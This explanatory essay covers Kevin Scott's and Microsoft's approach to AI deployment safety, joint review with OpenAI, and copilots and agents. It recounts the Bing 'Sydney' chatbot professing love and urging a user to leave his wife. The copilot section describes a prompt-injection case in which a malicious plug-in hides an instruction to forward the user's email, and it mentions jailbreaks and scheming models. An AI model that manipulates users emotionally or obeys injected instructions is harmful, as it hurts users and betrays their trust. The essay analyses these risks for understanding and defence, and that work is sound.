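# Kevin Scott's views on responsible AI, deployment safety and regulation

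## Kevin Scott's role and his approach to finding and containing harm

Kevin Scott is Microsoft's chief technology officer and led the company into its partnership with OpenAI, the laboratory that makes ChatGPT. He grew up in Gladys, a rural town in Virginia, and ran engineering teams at Google, the advertising firm AdMob and LinkedIn before he took the Microsoft post in January 2017. He still holds that post, according to *Kevin Scott*, his page on Microsoft's leadership site, and Daily Journal's *Microsoft CTO testifies as OpenAI defense rests in Musk lawsuit* (2026).

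Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI grew out of worry about Google. In June 2019 Scott told chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates in an email that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). That same month he and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI, and the board agreed. According to GeekWire, Scott argued that Microsoft needed a customer that would push its Azure cloud hard enough to show what Microsoft had to build.

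Scott uses a few terms repeatedly when he discusses risk. A foundation model is a large AI model trained once on broad data and then used for many different tasks. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A developer can publish the weights, or keep them and offer API access, which lets customers use the model through the developer's servers. The developer can then monitor, limit or withdraw that use. A red team tries to make a system misbehave so that the developer finds faults before release. A meta prompt is a set of hidden standing instructions that a product adds to whatever the user types.

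### The "blast radius" argument

Scott explained his approach in May 2022, in Tech Brew's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott thinks AI should be regulated*. He said it is "theoretically impossible to write a set of software that has no bugs", so a company will always release things that behave in ways its engineers did not expect. He concluded that developers should reduce the harms they can anticipate, then get the APIs and tools into people's hands as quickly as possible, with the means already in place to limit the "blast radius" of any problems that emerge later. On this view, responding quickly to problems is at least as important as predicting them.

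Scott's claim about software in general is too strong if taken literally. Engineers have proved mathematically that some programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, do what their specifications require. But such a proof requires a specification, and nobody can write one that rules out every chatbot remark that might mislead or upset somebody, so Scott's conclusion still holds for language models.

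Containment is more necessary for AI than for other software, but also less dependable. A programmer can usually find the lines that cause an ordinary bug and change them, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights at once. Retraining is slow, so a company in a hurry works around the fault by filtering outputs or rewriting the meta prompt. The tendency stays in the model, and somebody may find another way to bring it out.

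### How Microsoft's Responsible AI process works

Microsoft handles the first half of Scott's procedure, reducing the harms one can anticipate, through an internal review it calls its Responsible AI process. The review rests on six principles, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. These principles are too general to decide much, so the working document is the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft published the second version in June 2022, together with the template for the Standard's main form, the Impact Assessment (Microsoft, 2022).

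A team that wants to build or deploy an AI system begins with that form. The team's answers show whether the system falls under a Restricted Use, which carries its own requirements, or a Sensitive Use, which the team must report to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Under the Standard, teams must check their systems against both definitions again at least once a year. Owen Larter of Microsoft told Canadian parliamentarians, in evidence published on openparliament.ca, that any one of three triggers sets off a sensitive-use review: a consequential effect on a person's legal position or life opportunities, a risk of physical or psychological injury, or a threat to human rights.

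Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company handles a request for face recognition. An employee enters the proposed uses in a central intake tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", the colleague who handles such cases, gathers the facts, assesses the likely effect on individuals and society, and searches past cases for guidance that applies. If there is none, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body. The Standard also covers the more basic question of whether a system can do its intended job at all. On those grounds, Microsoft decided to closely examine every system that purports to read people's emotions.

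Scott has said that no team at Microsoft may opt out of this process. Larter likewise described the Standard as binding on any team that develops or deploys AI. A joint board with OpenAI conducts a second review of systems that run on OpenAI's models.

The programme has grown a good deal since Scott described it. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a wave of adoption and customers who wanted to know how the company had scaled its governance. Microsoft then rebuilt the Standard. According to its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version sets separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, which also depend on whether Microsoft develops or deploys them. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios so that the company can revise them as capabilities change.

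In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft reports more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of them concerned agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. The company also reports nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten per working day. It says it is shifting from one-off assessments at release towards continuous governance, and in 2025 it wrote incident-response playbooks for 13 topics. This is close to what Scott argued for in 2022, which was to assume that review will miss something and prepare for it.

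The rule against opting out determines which teams face a review, and the count of reviews shows how many did, but neither shows how often a reviewer stopped a product or changed it in a way that cost money. Scott has proposed a tougher test. In 2024, in Positive Leadership's *Empowering people with AI (with Kevin Scott)*, he compared responsible AI to accounting, with a company publishing its standard, running internal controls to keep to it, and letting others audit the result. Microsoft does some of this. It publishes the Standard and an annual report, and it holds certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, across a broad set of products. The certification attests that Microsoft has a working management system, but the company's own staff still judge whether a particular launch is wise.

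### The language model that Microsoft withheld

When Tech Brew asked Scott what would warrant halting an AI project, he described a case in which the process had stopped something he wanted himself. Because Scott is a powerful person, this is better evidence than any count.

Some years before 2022, Microsoft planned to open-source a large language model, including its weights. Scott was among those pushing hardest for it. He wanted researchers outside the company to experiment with the model, partly so they would find harms and uses Microsoft had not thought of. Reviewers in the Responsible AI process then flagged a long list of potential harms that the company would not have known how to control after a public release.

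Scott named the model only as a member of Microsoft's Turing family, a precursor of the Megatron-Turing model that the company announced in 2021. He said that people might use it to generate disinformation, and that developers without a proper framework for thinking about harm might carry its biases into their own products. He stressed that these developers need not be malicious, just wrong about what the model was safe for.

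Microsoft dropped the open release and set up an academic programme. It gave partner institutions controlled access so that they could study the model, while keeping it from people who would use it to do harm. Scott still got the outside scrutiny he had wanted, but he gave up the openness that would have let in critics Microsoft would not have thought to invite.

The story carries more weight because Scott lost the argument, which shows that the process could overrule the chief technology officer. But it is Scott's own account, and the decision lost Microsoft no sales, only some goodwill among researchers, because the company had meant to give the model away. The decision also could not keep such models out of circulation for long. By July 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, had published the weights of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters.

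Still, the reasoning matters for the "blast radius" argument. A customer with API access can also produce disinformation or build a biased product, but Microsoft can cut that customer off.

### Bing and "Sydney"

In the second case, Microsoft faced a competitor. On 7 February 2023 it announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. "A race starts today," Nadella said, according to TIME's profile of Scott. A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with the chatbot for about two hours and at one point asked about its "shadow self". The chatbot gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the product, said it loved him, and told him to leave his wife.

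Scott explained the episode in May 2023 on The Verge's podcast Decoder. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one. In a short, ordinary exchange, a few sensible words have most of the probability. Scott said that in a very long and odd conversation, the probability is spread more evenly, so the draw is closer to random. The invented figures below illustrate this for a reply that begins "The museum opens at".

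| Next word | Short, ordinary chat (peaked) | Long, odd chat (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| nine | 90% | 24% |
| ten | 5% | 22% |
| eleven | 3% | 20% |
| noon | 1% | 18% |
| midnight | 1% | 16% |

The chatbot writes "midnight" once in a hundred replies with the peaked distribution and almost once in six with the flat one. A single such word is a small error, but the model then continues from it, and a long conversation involves thousands of draws.

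This only partly explains Sydney's behavior. Text drawn from flat distributions should change subject, contradict itself and eventually turn into nonsense. But the chatbot kept to one voice and one theme, and when Roose tried to change the subject, it went back to declaring its love for him. That looks like a peaked distribution with the peak in the wrong place. A language model takes the whole conversation so far as its input, so a page of romantic declarations makes another one the most likely continuation. Roose's question about a shadow self may have started this pattern.

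The two accounts are compatible if flatness explains how the conversation went off course and the growing transcript explains why it never recovered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each exchange has a 2% chance of shifting the chatbot into the persona, and that it stays there once it has shifted. The chance that it has shifted is then about 10% after five exchanges and about 70% after sixty.

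Microsoft's first remedy, ten days after the launch, was to cap conversations at five exchanges a session and fifty a day. The cap would help under either explanation, so its success is not evidence for Scott's. The company also changed the meta prompt and then, Scott told The Verge, ran its tests again. Retesting matters because a meta prompt applies to every conversation, and an instruction that suppresses one kind of bad answer can spoil good ones or cause a different fault.

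Microsoft contained the problem well because it had admitted only people from a waiting list, ran the model on servers it controlled, and could make a change for every user at once. The critics objected to the decision to launch. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that the chatbot sometimes defamed real people and left users deeply disturbed. He found it bizarre that Microsoft had removed guardrails that worked fairly well in ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to a complaint about a misbehaving "Sidney" that a user had posted on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, more than two months before the launch. If Marcus was right about what that post described, the fault was one of the harms Microsoft could have anticipated.

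Scott called the Roose conversation an "outlier" and told The Verge that the behaviour was unsettling but not unsafe. He had some grounds for this, since Roose was an experienced reporter deliberately testing the limits, and he came away troubled but unharmed. But outliers occur constantly in a product used by the public. If one conversation in ten thousand goes this way, a million conversations will include a hundred like it, and some of those will involve people who are lonely or ill.

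The reply is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own rules, which list psychological injury as one of the triggers for a sensitive-use review. By 2026 the company had a Sensitive Interactions Policy for its consumer chatbots that named emotional dependency and misplaced trust among the risks. Scott's distinction fairly describes what happened to one man, but it is a weaker standard for deciding what to release than the one Microsoft later adopted.

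### What a company can take back

Containment worked for Bing, though Microsoft did not trust it for the Turing model, and a simple calculation helps explain why. Suppose a fault does a fixed amount of harm, *h*, each day, and the company takes *d* days to notice it and *f* days to fix it. Behind an API, the harm stops after the fix, at a total of *h* × (*d* + *f*). For Bing, *d* + *f* was ten days counted from the launch, or nearly three months counted from the forum complaint.

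The formula fails for published weights. The company can release a corrected model, but only users who choose to install it get the correction, and malicious users won't. If a fifth of the copies are never updated, a fifth of the daily harm continues indefinitely. Scott never states the rule in these terms, but the Turing decision makes sense only if he accepts something like it. His 2022 argument for quick release was about APIs and tools, which a company can withdraw.

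Slow detection is a weakness even when a model is offered through an API, because a fast response is no use against a harm that nobody reports. A national newspaper reported Bing's fault, but the biases that worried reviewers of the Turing model would have shown up, if at all, as slightly worse treatment of some people by products under other companies' names.

Scott acknowledged in the 2024 interview that some harms have too large an *h*, or are too permanent, for any speed of response to be enough. Microsoft had long had technology that could do "interesting things with voices", he said, but had chosen not to deploy it because the risk of fraud far outweighed the benefits. His own team used it in one narrow setting, to record the voices of people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech, so that an AI system could give them their voices back. He wanted the company to detect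 and mitigate ordinary misuse very quickly, but to prevent outcomes that are "really bad". Others at Microsoft have listed such outcomes, including Steph Ballard, its director of responsible AI practice, who names biological and chemical weapons among the "frontier risks" described in UW iSchool's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026).

This leaves a gap in the argument, because a company can apply the exception for very bad harms only if it foresees them, and containment is meant for harms that nobody foresaw. If the company does not know what its system will do, it also cannot be sure that it will be able to reverse the damage.

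The best answer open to Scott is to limit what a system can do, which takes less foresight than predicting what it will do. Microsoft set such limits when it put Bing behind a waiting list and when it kept the Turing weights in-house and granted access by agreement. Its 2026 controls for agents apply the same idea to single actions by letting a developer require approval before an agent takes a sensitive or irreversible step.

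## The joint Microsoft–OpenAI review before release

OpenAI trained the model behind the new Bing, so a review of Microsoft's own work could cover only part of the risk. The two companies therefore share a second review, in which their Deployment Safety Board examines systems built on OpenAI's models before release. Scott described the board on The Verge's podcast in May 2023, three months after the Bing launch. Microsoft gave a fuller official account that October, when it set out its safety policies for the UK government's AI Safety Summit.

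### How a review works

Microsoft says a review starts when a model reaches a capability threshold that the two companies have defined together, and takes place before the model is first released or used in a product ("downstream deployment"). Teams then document how they looked for risks, how they measured them and what they did about them. The documents include red-team results and, where the companies think it appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. The board's review also covers "capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do.

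According to Microsoft's description of its work on Bing, Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed the model together, and a team of experts then attacked the application over several rounds. Other testers used Bing as ordinary people would, looking for harm that arises without malice. Microsoft also built measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), harmful content and answers that no source supports.

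The testers repeat their attacks because a model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. If a prompt produces a bad answer once in fifty attempts, a tester who tries it once will miss the fault 98% of the time, while one who tries it a hundred times will miss it about 13% of the time.

After the joint review, Microsoft conducts its own review of the finished product, where filters and a meta prompt may have removed a fault that the bare model still has. Microsoft says the joint process began in 2021 and that the companies have used it for several models, including GPT-4.

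Neither company appears to have published the names of the board's members, its thresholds or any refusals. Microsoft also did not say whether the companies vote or must agree, or what happens when they disagree. Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, co-chair the company's Responsible AI Council, which takes up difficult questions inside Microsoft. It is not public whether Scott also sits on the joint board.

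### Which launches the board reviews

Scott told The Verge that everything Microsoft launches with an OpenAI model goes through the board. But under Microsoft's thresholds, some launches would not need the board's review.

| Launch | Joint review on Scott's account? | Joint review under Microsoft's thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| A much more capable OpenAI model | Yes | Yes |
| A cheaper version of an approved model, with no new abilities | Yes | Perhaps not |
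| A companion chatbot that runs on a weak OpenAI model | Yes | No |

If Scott was exactly right, the board has far too much to read. Microsoft now reviews roughly ten generative AI products and features each working day, and if half of them used OpenAI's models, the board would receive about five files a day. The number was surely lower in 2023, but at anything near that rate the members would have to delegate, and a review would often consist only of somebody checking a form.

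If Microsoft's description was exact, the board can read each file properly, but it never sees companion chatbots, which could seriously harm a lonely user without being very capable. The process is also circular, because a model's abilities trigger the review, but the companies rely on the review to find out what those abilities are. They need a simpler test first, such as a benchmark score or the amount of computing used in training. A model with a dangerous skill that this test misses may never reach the board.

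Both accounts are probably roughly right. Scott was speaking in an interview, and Microsoft's own product review may cover what falls below the thresholds. But the difference between them matters for a model like GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023.

That model came up in the 2026 trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's conversion into a for-profit. Musk's lawyer accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of releasing the model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reported. Jurors also watched a deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, she said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Altman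 had apparently cited OpenAI's general counsel, who told Murati he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, so she was not a straightforwardly hostile witness. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but its verdict concerned Musk's claims about the company's conversion, not what the review rules required.

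By Scott's account, GPT-4 Turbo clearly needed a review because it was an OpenAI model. Under the thresholds, someone could argue that a cheaper version of an approved model did not cross a new threshold. If OpenAI's executives could not agree whether the rule applied, either the rule was unclear or someone was ignoring it.

### Who else can stop a release

OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body, oversees the company and appoints the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. Microsoft had no seat on the board at the time.

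Some of the directors also sit on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the company announced in 2024. The committee has the final say over the release of new OpenAI models, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the committee, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If that account is right, the committee could stop a model that the joint board had approved, but it is less clear whether it could stop Microsoft from putting an existing model into a new product.

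The committee is somewhat more independent of commercial interests than the joint Deployment Safety Board. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI because nearly all of its nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano. The joint board, by contrast, belongs to two companies that both earn money when a model ships.

### The Bing test in India

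The most serious allegation about the Deployment Safety Board is that Microsoft bypassed it. The New York Times published the allegation in June 2024. It came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April. He said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

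Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" reviewed and approved it.

At that point the charge was hearsay against a flat denial. It was also Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out. The evidence has since become much stronger:

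- *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors.
- Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.
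- An investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker reached the same conclusion in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft then confirmed the test.

Only Madhyamam, a regional Indian outlet, reported a confirmation, so that report is weak evidence. The other accounts all seem to come from people at OpenAI, which makes them less independent than they look. Even so, sworn testimony and two long investigations are stronger evidence than one spokesman's denial, and the test probably happened as Kokotajlo described.

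In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That description may apply only to the start of the tests, so it does not establish which model Microsoft was using two years later.

Shaw's mention of a predecessor also appears to conflict with what Microsoft told the UK government eight months earlier, in October 2023. Microsoft said then that it had set up the joint board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the companies had a procedure in 2021 and only later turned it into a formal board. In that case, GPT-4 went through a looser review than Microsoft's description suggests. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, The Verge reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s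 battle*.

Nobody has shown that the test in India did serious harm, but Microsoft missed a warning from it. According to Fortune (2023), users in India seem to have encountered the chatbot's odd behaviour months before Kevin Roose did. The forum complaint that Gary Marcus found is consistent with this. A board that had reviewed the test and followed its results could have seen the Sydney problem before the February launch.

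OpenAI may have foreseen some of the problems anyway. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* describes a report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against launching so early. If that is right, and the joint reviewers approved the launch as Shaw said, then Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's doubts.

The episode also bears on Scott's "blast radius" argument. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in 2024, told the New York Times that he had not signed up for an attitude of "Let's put things out into the world and see what happens". Saunders was talking about OpenAI, but an unfriendly critic might describe Scott's method in much the same way. Scott would have to answer that somebody watches what happens and acts on it, but if Kokotajlo is right, the board received the reports from India and did not act.

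### Whether OpenAI's directors could rely on an approval

The joint board's decisions protect people only if those in charge are told accurately what it decided. According to the summary of Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that it had approved only one. Of the other two, one would have let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), and the other would have let them use it as a personal assistant.

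This is some evidence in the board's favour, since it had evidently not approved everything. But withholding approval achieves little if the chief executive says it was given, and in this case a director found the error only because she asked for paperwork. TechCrunch lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman a year later.

### Money and independence

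Both companies had strong financial reasons to want releases. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set that target. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case and found that Murati's notes from 2022 recorded a revenue target of $100 million for OpenAI. According to the notes, Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to hit it to justify the next investment, of as much as $10 billion. Because this is Murati's record of Altman's version of what Scott said, it is weak evidence of Scott's words, though better evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed in the year of the India test.

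Shared incentives remove much of the value of a second reviewer. If each company alone would miss one dangerous fault in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same fault one time in twenty-five. But if they read the same file and hoped for the same answer, that rate would rise towards one in five.

Scott has argued that OpenAI's independence is good for Microsoft because it pushes the company to do better. He was talking about technical ambition, and the court documents support him on that, since he based his case for the 2019 investment on what a demanding customer would force Microsoft to build. He did not extend the argument to safety, but one could, because an independent partner can refuse to go along with Microsoft more easily than one of its own departments could. However, a partner that pushes for bigger models may well push for earlier releases too.

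OpenAI's independence also had limits. When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary that could hire him and his staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. While negotiating his return, Altman sent Nadella and Scott names for a new board. Scott answered one of them with a "strong no" and then "Strong strong no". The candidate's name is redacted in the published messages, and nothing in them suggests that Scott objected to anyone's views on safety. Still, Toner, the director who had checked what the joint board approved, lost her seat in the settlement.

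GeekWire's reports on the documents and on Scott's testimony in May 2026 cover his doubts about OpenAI's plans, the investment and the fight over Altman. They contain nothing about his part in the Deployment Safety Board.

### After the companies revised their partnership

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their deal in 2026, as the Musk trial began. OpenAI can now serve its products on any cloud, and Amazon moved quickly to offer OpenAI's models. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, GeekWire reported. Neither company appears to have said whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets.

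If the joint review still takes place, its circumstances have changed. If Microsoft alone objects to a model, customers can now get it from Amazon, so a refusal costs Microsoft sales and protects fewer people than before. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did, so it can more easily turn down a Microsoft launch it thinks is premature.

Microsoft has meanwhile set its own thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). They cover five kinds of ability: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft may deploy a model that it rates as low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, but a model rated high or critical needs further review and more safety and security measures first. This resembles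 the joint process of 2023, except that it involves only one company and outsiders can at least read the thresholds.

Microsoft also offers models from other developers, including Anthropic and Meta. Its Responsible AI process covers the products it builds on them, and in 2023 it turned on its content filter by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted for Meta. It does not appear to have described a joint board with any developer except OpenAI. Such a board could have done little about Llama 2, because Meta had already published the weights.

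## AI as a copilot, and the move towards agents

Both of Microsoft's reviews take place before a release. Scott originally relied on users to catch the mistakes a model makes in daily use after that. He calls software built on this idea a copilot, an AI assistant that helps with a task while a person directs it and checks the result. An agent does more of the work between instructions. In *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI can save the web*, a 2025 interview for The Verge, Scott told Patel that people should be able to "delegate increasingly complicated tasks over time" to an agent. With full automation, nobody directs the software or checks what it does before it takes effect.

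Suppose a woman in Leeds has a meeting in London on Friday, and the software misreads the date and picks a train on Saturday. If it only suggests a train, she books the ticket herself on the railway's website and will probably notice the mistake when she enters the date. If it fills in the form and waits for her to click "confirm", it does an agent's work, but she can still stop it if she reads the screen. If it finds the meeting in her calendar and buys the ticket unasked, she discovers the mistake only after the purchase, from the receipt or at the station.

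The invented figures below assume 1,000 bookings, of which the software gets 2% wrong.

| What the software does | Wrong trains chosen | Errors the user catches | Wrong tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a train, and the user books it | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Books after the user confirms | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Books unasked | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The model is equally good in every row. If the user clicks "confirm" without reading, she might as well let the software book unasked.

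Scott always meant copilots to carry out tasks as well as make suggestions. *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that in May 2023 he presented tools for building copilots, with plug-ins that would let them book airline tickets, order meals and schedule meetings. A technology executive told Albergotti that people would not trust copilots with these tasks.

### Why Scott wanted a person in charge

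One of Scott's reasons is practical. In May 2023 he said that models still needed a person to steer them, but that the copilot idea set no limit on what AI might do later. He explained this more fully in mid-2024 in Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, saying that the more general a copilot is, the harder it is to make it act precisely on a user's behalf, and that the user has to answer for its mistakes. He also feared that people who saw many errors would decide the product did not work and avoid it for a long time.

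His interviewer, Pat Grady, said that companies could automate most of a task quickly but struggled with the last couple of percent, which they needed before they could trust the software from end to end. That last part matters because errors accumulate over many steps. Software that gets each step right 98% of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake only 67% of the time. A person who checks along the way can catch an error before the next step builds on it. At 99.9% per step, the software completes all twenty correctly 98% of the time, so there is much less practical reason to check each one.

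Scott's other reason is that he prefers tools that strengthen people's work to tools that replace it. He told Sequoia Capital that Microsoft chose the name Copilot fairly deliberately, so that its developers would think about how to help somebody who does cognitive work. He wanted technology that was "assistive, not substitutive". In Capgemini's *Turning scarcity into abundance*, he argued that companies are unlikely to win by replacing workers with AI purely to cut costs, without reinvesting the savings in their staff. This forecast could be wrong for a business such as invoice processing, where customers mostly want the lowest price.

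Scott argued more broadly in a May 2024 interview with the newsletter Stratechery that we will be "extremely disinterested in things where there aren't humans in the loop". He pointed out that computers have been better than people at chess since 1997, yet people follow the human champions and ignore games between machines. The example doesn't fully support his claim, because people watch chess for the players but want a train ticket booked only so they can travel.

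Scott told Stratechery that AI would remain a tool, but not a weak one. In the same interview he predicted that a computer, probably with human help, would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before a mathematician did.

Neither reason rules out autonomy in principle. The practical one weakens as models improve, and the preference doesn't apply when someone would rather not do the work at all. Scott has felt that way himself. In Every's *Microsoft’s CTO on How to Build Enduring Businesses in the AI Era*, from 2024, he hoped that within two or three years a model could "synthesize a Kevin Scott" to serve as Microsoft's technology chief. He was probably half joking, but he would be unlikely to suggest handing over his own job if he objected to autonomous software in principle.

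### Safeguards for copilots

In 2023 Scott described several ways to make a copilot's work easier to check. One was co-auditing in Excel, where the software helps the user review what it has just done. For instance, it might highlight the cells that a formula adds up, so that an accountant can see that December is missing. Bing Chat cited its sources, so readers could compare its answers with them. For code, Scott relied on users who know the programming language to review what the copilot writes.

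All of these leave the final check to the user. A citation helps only users who open the cited page, and some will take the link itself as proof.

Plug-ins, which connect a copilot to outside services such as a railway's booking system, needed a different kind of protection because users cannot see what happens inside them. A malicious plug-in might return a timetable that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. The model receives the train times and the instruction as one stretch of text and may follow the instruction, while the user sees only the train times. As a precaution, Microsoft started with plug-ins that it built itself or with partners.

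Scott thought a malicious plug-in was a more likely near-term danger than a scheming model, one that deceives people to pursue its own aims. This was a sensible view in 2023, since the plug-in attack requires only an ordinary criminal and a model that follows instructions too readily. Microsoft also did not have to be sure which danger was more likely before it acted, because neither a criminal nor a scheming model can use a copilot to forward the user's email if the copilot cannot reach it.

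### Whether people catch the errors

The copilot idea depends on a user who can check the output. Scott's own example, code in a language he has not used for 25 years, shows how that can fail. He could probably follow the general logic, but he might miss a mistake that somebody who writes the language daily would see at once. A copilot is also most useful to him in such a language, because he needs less help writing code in the languages he knows well enough to check easily.

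People who know a subject also miss errors. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice or ignore it. Half of the doctors had sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Graders who did not know who was in which group scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Since the advice differed in only three cases, the gap in those three was presumably about 23 points.

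The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The trial was small and tested them on paper rather than in a clinic. The AI answers also contained far more errors than a good product would make. The frequent errors may have kept the doctors alert, because someone who has just seen fifty correct answers has little reason to check the next one closely.

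In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) studied 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants randomly assigned to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because each error they found meant more work. This gives some support to co-auditing, which makes checking easier, but an Excel user still has to fix whatever errors the check finds. Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. If the same holds in offices, the employees most eager to adopt copilots will be among the least reliable at checking their output.

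In *Systems & AI* (2026), a conversation at a Cisco event in February, Scott agreed with an interviewer that code review had become the bottleneck. He said that the most ambitious teams at Microsoft can use coding agents only as much as their attention allows. He also warned developers not to confuse activity with progress, since an agent can produce a lot of code with no guarantee that it is good.

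That June, Scott described using AI on a flight back from Japan to build an app for sending memes to his teenage children. He thought he had made 65 pull requests, or sets of proposed changes to the program, which is about one every nine minutes on a ten-hour flight. He called the app valueless except for his own enjoyment, so it hardly mattered how closely he read the code. But a reviewer working at that pace on a bank's software would be approving most changes without checking them properly.

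### From checking steps to granting permissions

By September 2024 Scott was looking beyond copilots to agents. At an investor conference that month, he agreed when the host asked whether agents would plan and carry out long tasks across several systems, according to the transcript in Microsoft's *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology* (2024). He said ChatGPT could already write a detailed plan, and the next step was for an agent to carry it out. The user would then approve a plan and leave the individual steps to the software.

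In 2025 he turned to what agents would need in order to act, mainly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and sources of information. He compared it to HTTP, the protocol that lets any browser load a page from any website. GeekWire's *What AI can learn from the browser wars* (2025) covered his call for such open standards.

Scott expected agents to change when people pay attention to a task. He told Patel that people currently sit at a browser until a task is finished, but an agent would work "while your attention is elsewhere". In Every's *Microsoft's AI Vision*, from the same month, he described an agent that works for some time, reports its progress and hands the job back. The user of such an agent checks its work at the end, when it may already have paid for the Saturday ticket.

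When Patel asked whether he had seen anything that would definitely succeed, Scott said no, apart from software engineering and demonstrations. He also said that Microsoft and OpenAI still ran their joint Deployment Safety Board, so the review before release was still in place at that point in the move towards agents.

Scott proposed a system of permissions in place of step-by-step checking. He told Every that each agent would have an identity, so that other systems could identify whom it was acting for and check what it was allowed to see. The agent would work out which systems a task required and ask the user for access. The administrators of those systems would also have a say in whether to grant it.

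For the train booking, the user might let the agent read her calendar and spend up to £100 with the railway, but not open her email. These limits would give her real protection against the malicious timetable, but they wouldn't stop the agent from booking the wrong date, because a £60 Saturday ticket is within every permission she gave. Scott's proposal applies his "blast radius" argument to a single agent. It limits the damage an error can do, but somebody still has to find the error.

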